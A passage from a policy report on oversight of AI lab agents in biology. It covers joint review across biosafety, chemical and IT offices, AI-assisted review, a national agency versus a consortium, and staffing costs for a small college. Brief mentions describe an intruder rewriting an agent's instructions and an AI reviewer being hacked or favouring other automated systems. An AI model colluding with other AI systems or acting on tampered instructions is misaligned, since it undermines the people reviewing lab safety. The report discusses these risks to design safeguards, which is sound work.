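But an expert can't help if the committee never learns that a project uses an agent. *Governing synthetic biology and artificial intelligence (AI) convergence* (Masisi, Amougou and colleagues, 2026) reviewed biosafety laws and institutions in several African countries, including Nigeria, South Africa, Kenya, Ghana, Uganda and Ethiopia. It found no biosafety body that is explicitly required to assess AI models that assist biological research, and no law or guidance that explicitly requires applicants to disclose that AI helped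 to design an experiment.

Masisi and colleagues chose documents for their relevance and didn't observe any reviews, so individual committees may ask about AI anyway. They don't blame the institutions, most of which predate the use of AI in biology. They propose covering AI in existing reviews and training the reviewers. That would work just as well in the United States, where the draft policy has the same gap. A committee could start by asking on its application form whether software chooses any of the experiments, which model it uses, and what it can order without a person's approval.

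### One review for three kinds of hazard

An agent can create biological, chemical and computer-security problems in the same run. Separate reviewers may each give sensible instructions that conflict, and the conflicts appear only when someone considers the instructions together. Suppose a robot grows bacteria and also runs reactions that leave acid in a shared waste bottle. The biosafety reviewer wants bleach in the bottle to kill the bacteria, but the chemical hygiene officer knows that bleach and acid release chlorine. The information security officer wants the control computer to install updates automatically, which could replace the software that the other two have tested.

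One objection to joint review is that it would be slower and leave nobody clearly in charge. If three offices each take two weeks and work one after another, a scientist waits six weeks. If one office refuses and the other two approve, the scientist may not know whose decision counts.

Much of the delay comes from reviewing in sequence, so the three reviewers could read one application and meet once. The institution should name a chair and let each reviewer block the work on a matter within their own field. That would be a new power for the chemical hygiene officer, whose federal role is only advisory. Joint review makes sense only when the laboratory sets or changes an agent's limits. The information security officer doesn't need to review a request to use one more gene from a familiar organism, for example.

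Joint review could also improve the response to incidents. Masisi and colleagues note that many countries have separate channels for reporting computer breaches and biosafety incidents, which can delay notification when an event is both. If an intruder changed an agent's instructions and the agent then spilled a culture, the security office might investigate the intrusion without telling anyone to check the laboratory.

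### Using AI to help with review

AI could take over some of the paperwork. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that it could help applicants include every required section, sort applications for reviewers, find similar projects to help committees decide consistently, and compare proposed genetic modifications with published ones. Guidelines for these uses barely exist, and Hosseini and colleagues call for them. They also argue that a person must always make the final decision.

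In their view, AI can't yet fully assess the risks of a project's procedures, the expertise of its staff, or its facilities and protective equipment. This is a judgement, not the result of a test on biosafety applications. The studies they cite are about research on human participants and mostly used old models. In one, ChatGPT, Poe Assistant and Google Bard reviewed ten cases and identified conflicts of interest and vulnerable participants, but their risk assessments were incomplete or inconsistent. Today's models would probably do better, but they would still need to be given local information, such as the fact that a safety cabinet failed its inspection last week.

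Hosseini and colleagues also worry that an AI reviewer could be hacked, or could favour projects run by other automated systems. Confidential research plans might leak if a committee pasted them into a commercial service. A model on the institution's own computers would keep the plans in-house but would need technical staff and maintenance, and their cost could use up the savings.

Applicants' use of AI may cause more trouble than reviewers' use. A novice can now submit a polished risk assessment for an organism they don't know how to handle, so a well-written application is weaker evidence of competence than it used to be. Committees can respond by talking to the applicant. In five minutes, they can ask what the applicant would do if the robot dropped a plate at midnight, a question that is hard to answer with AI-generated text.

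The safest use of an AI reviewer is to raise questions. If it reports that an application doesn't state the maximum volume, a person can check in seconds, so a false alarm wastes little time. Letting it approve work is much riskier, as the wrong approvals in the ChemTriage tests showed. Letting it block work automatically can also cause problems. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) warns that software that scores a workflow's risk before it runs needs accurate criteria and few false alarms to avoid obstructing legitimate work.

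### A national agency or a consortium

A national regulator could cover laboratories that have no committee. Gillum, Moritz and Koblentz (2024), in *Establishing a national biosafety and biosecurity agency for the United States*, propose an independent agency that would oversee life-science research regardless of who funds it. The agency would take over the Federal Select Agent Program and several other schemes, investigate incidents, keep a register of high-containment laboratories and assess new technologies. They list automated laboratories and AI among the emerging risks it would need to handle.

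They designed the agency around five features of good oversight identified by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress: independence, the ability to conduct reviews, technical expertise, transparency and the power to enforce rules. A local committee does worst on independence, because its members mostly work for the institution they oversee. NIH has a related problem, because it funds much of the research that its rules govern. In ABSA's surveys, a comment suggesting that oversight move from NIH to agencies with regulatory powers received nine likes.

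Gillum, Moritz and Koblentz accept that creating the agency would be politically difficult. Congress would have to give it power over private research, and existing agencies would have to give up staff and programmes. Even if the agency were created, its inspectors in Washington wouldn't know that a particular laboratory's autoclave keeps failing. The agency would also concentrate on biology, so OSHA would still be mainly responsible if a robot started a solvent fire.

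Committees' local knowledge is a good reason to keep them, but not to reject the agency, because under the proposal committees would still help monitor research. The agency could test widely used AI agents, train reviewers and inspect the riskiest sites, while committees assessed their own institutions' rooms and staff. The agency wouldn't need to license every robot. Tobias and Wahab's 2025 review of technology and policy notes that most self-driving laboratories work with small quantities, so the agency could concentrate on pathogens, toxins and large volumes.

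A consortium could start sooner because it needs no legislation. Fox and Martens think custom-built self-driving laboratories often suit a group of institutions better than a single one. Institutions that share a laboratory could also share safety reviewers, and companies could form a similar group to test the agents they all use.

Suppose 20 institutions use the same agent and each would spend 40 hours testing it, including 30 hours on tests that are identical everywhere. Testing separately would take 800 hours in total. If the consortium runs the shared tests once and each institution spends 10 hours testing the agent with its own robots and rooms, the total is 230 hours.

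The members of an industry consortium would be paying for tests they wanted their own products to pass, and a careless company could stay out. Publishing the tests and all the results, including failures, would make favouritism easier to detect, and customers and insurers could pressure companies to join. A consortium would be a useful source of shared expertise, but it would still be a poor substitute for a regulator because it couldn't close a dangerous laboratory.

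### What a small institution would need

This example assumes a small college with 20 biological applications a year and one lab agent doing 1,000 runs a day at BSL-2. *The activity of French Research Ethics Committees* gives the best available figure for the time ordinary review takes. It combined committees' activity in 1994 with a 2004 estimate of their workload. Not counting meetings or training, the average committee spent 934 hours a year on 39 protocols and about as many revisions and amendments, or about 24 hours per protocol. The other figures below are assumptions.

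| Task | Hours a year |
|---|---|
| Ordinary applications, 20 at 24 hours each | 480 |
| Meetings, with seven people at six two-hour meetings | 84 |
| Setting the agent's limits and testing it before it starts | 40 |
| Retesting after four updates, at 12 hours each | 48 |
| Requests outside the limits, ten minutes on each of 250 days | 42 |
| Reading logs, two hours a week for 50 weeks | 100 |
| Total | 794 |

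The total is about half of one full-time job (1,600 hours a year), spread over several people. The agent accounts for 230 hours of that total. Tran gives the average pay of an American biosafety professional in 2024 as about $127,000. With 30% added for benefits, each hour costs about $103, so the whole programme would cost about $82,000 a year and the agent's share about $24,000. These estimates leave out training, equipment and anyone on call at night.

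The French figure may be too high for biosafety. About half of it, 12 hours per protocol, was administrative work. At that rate, Seoul's single administrator would have needed more than 2,400 hours a year to handle 200 protocols. If the true figure were a third lower, the college would save 160 hours.

The draft policy could also save time by letting one member approve lower-risk work. One respondent to ABSA's surveys reported a committee chair's estimate that 75% of the committee's work could go through a shorter route like this. If 15 of the college's 20 applications did, and each took half as long, the college would save 180 hours, most of what the agent needs. The saving would be smaller if the draft's wider scope brought in research that the college doesn't currently review.

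The amount of oversight the agent needs depends heavily on its limits. The table assumes that one condition in 1,000 falls outside them. If one in 100 did, those requests would take about 417 hours a year instead of 42, and overseeing the agent would take about 605 hours in all. With five agents like the one in the table, the college would need 1,714 hours of oversight a year, more than one full-time person could provide.

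A single half-time officer wouldn't be enough even if the work fit within those hours, because the officer will sometimes be ill or on holiday. The college needs a trained deputy or an agreement with a neighbouring institution to cover absences, and the agent should stop if neither is available. Some institutions hire a company to run their biosafety committee. The company can provide expertise, but someone on site still has to inspect the laboratory and respond to alarms.

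If the college can't provide the 230 hours, its committee can approve a smaller project. It could allow an optimiser to vary temperature and concentration within a fixed range, or let the agent work with harmless strains for one month a year. It could also ask the investigator to send the work to a shared laboratory that has the staff to review it.
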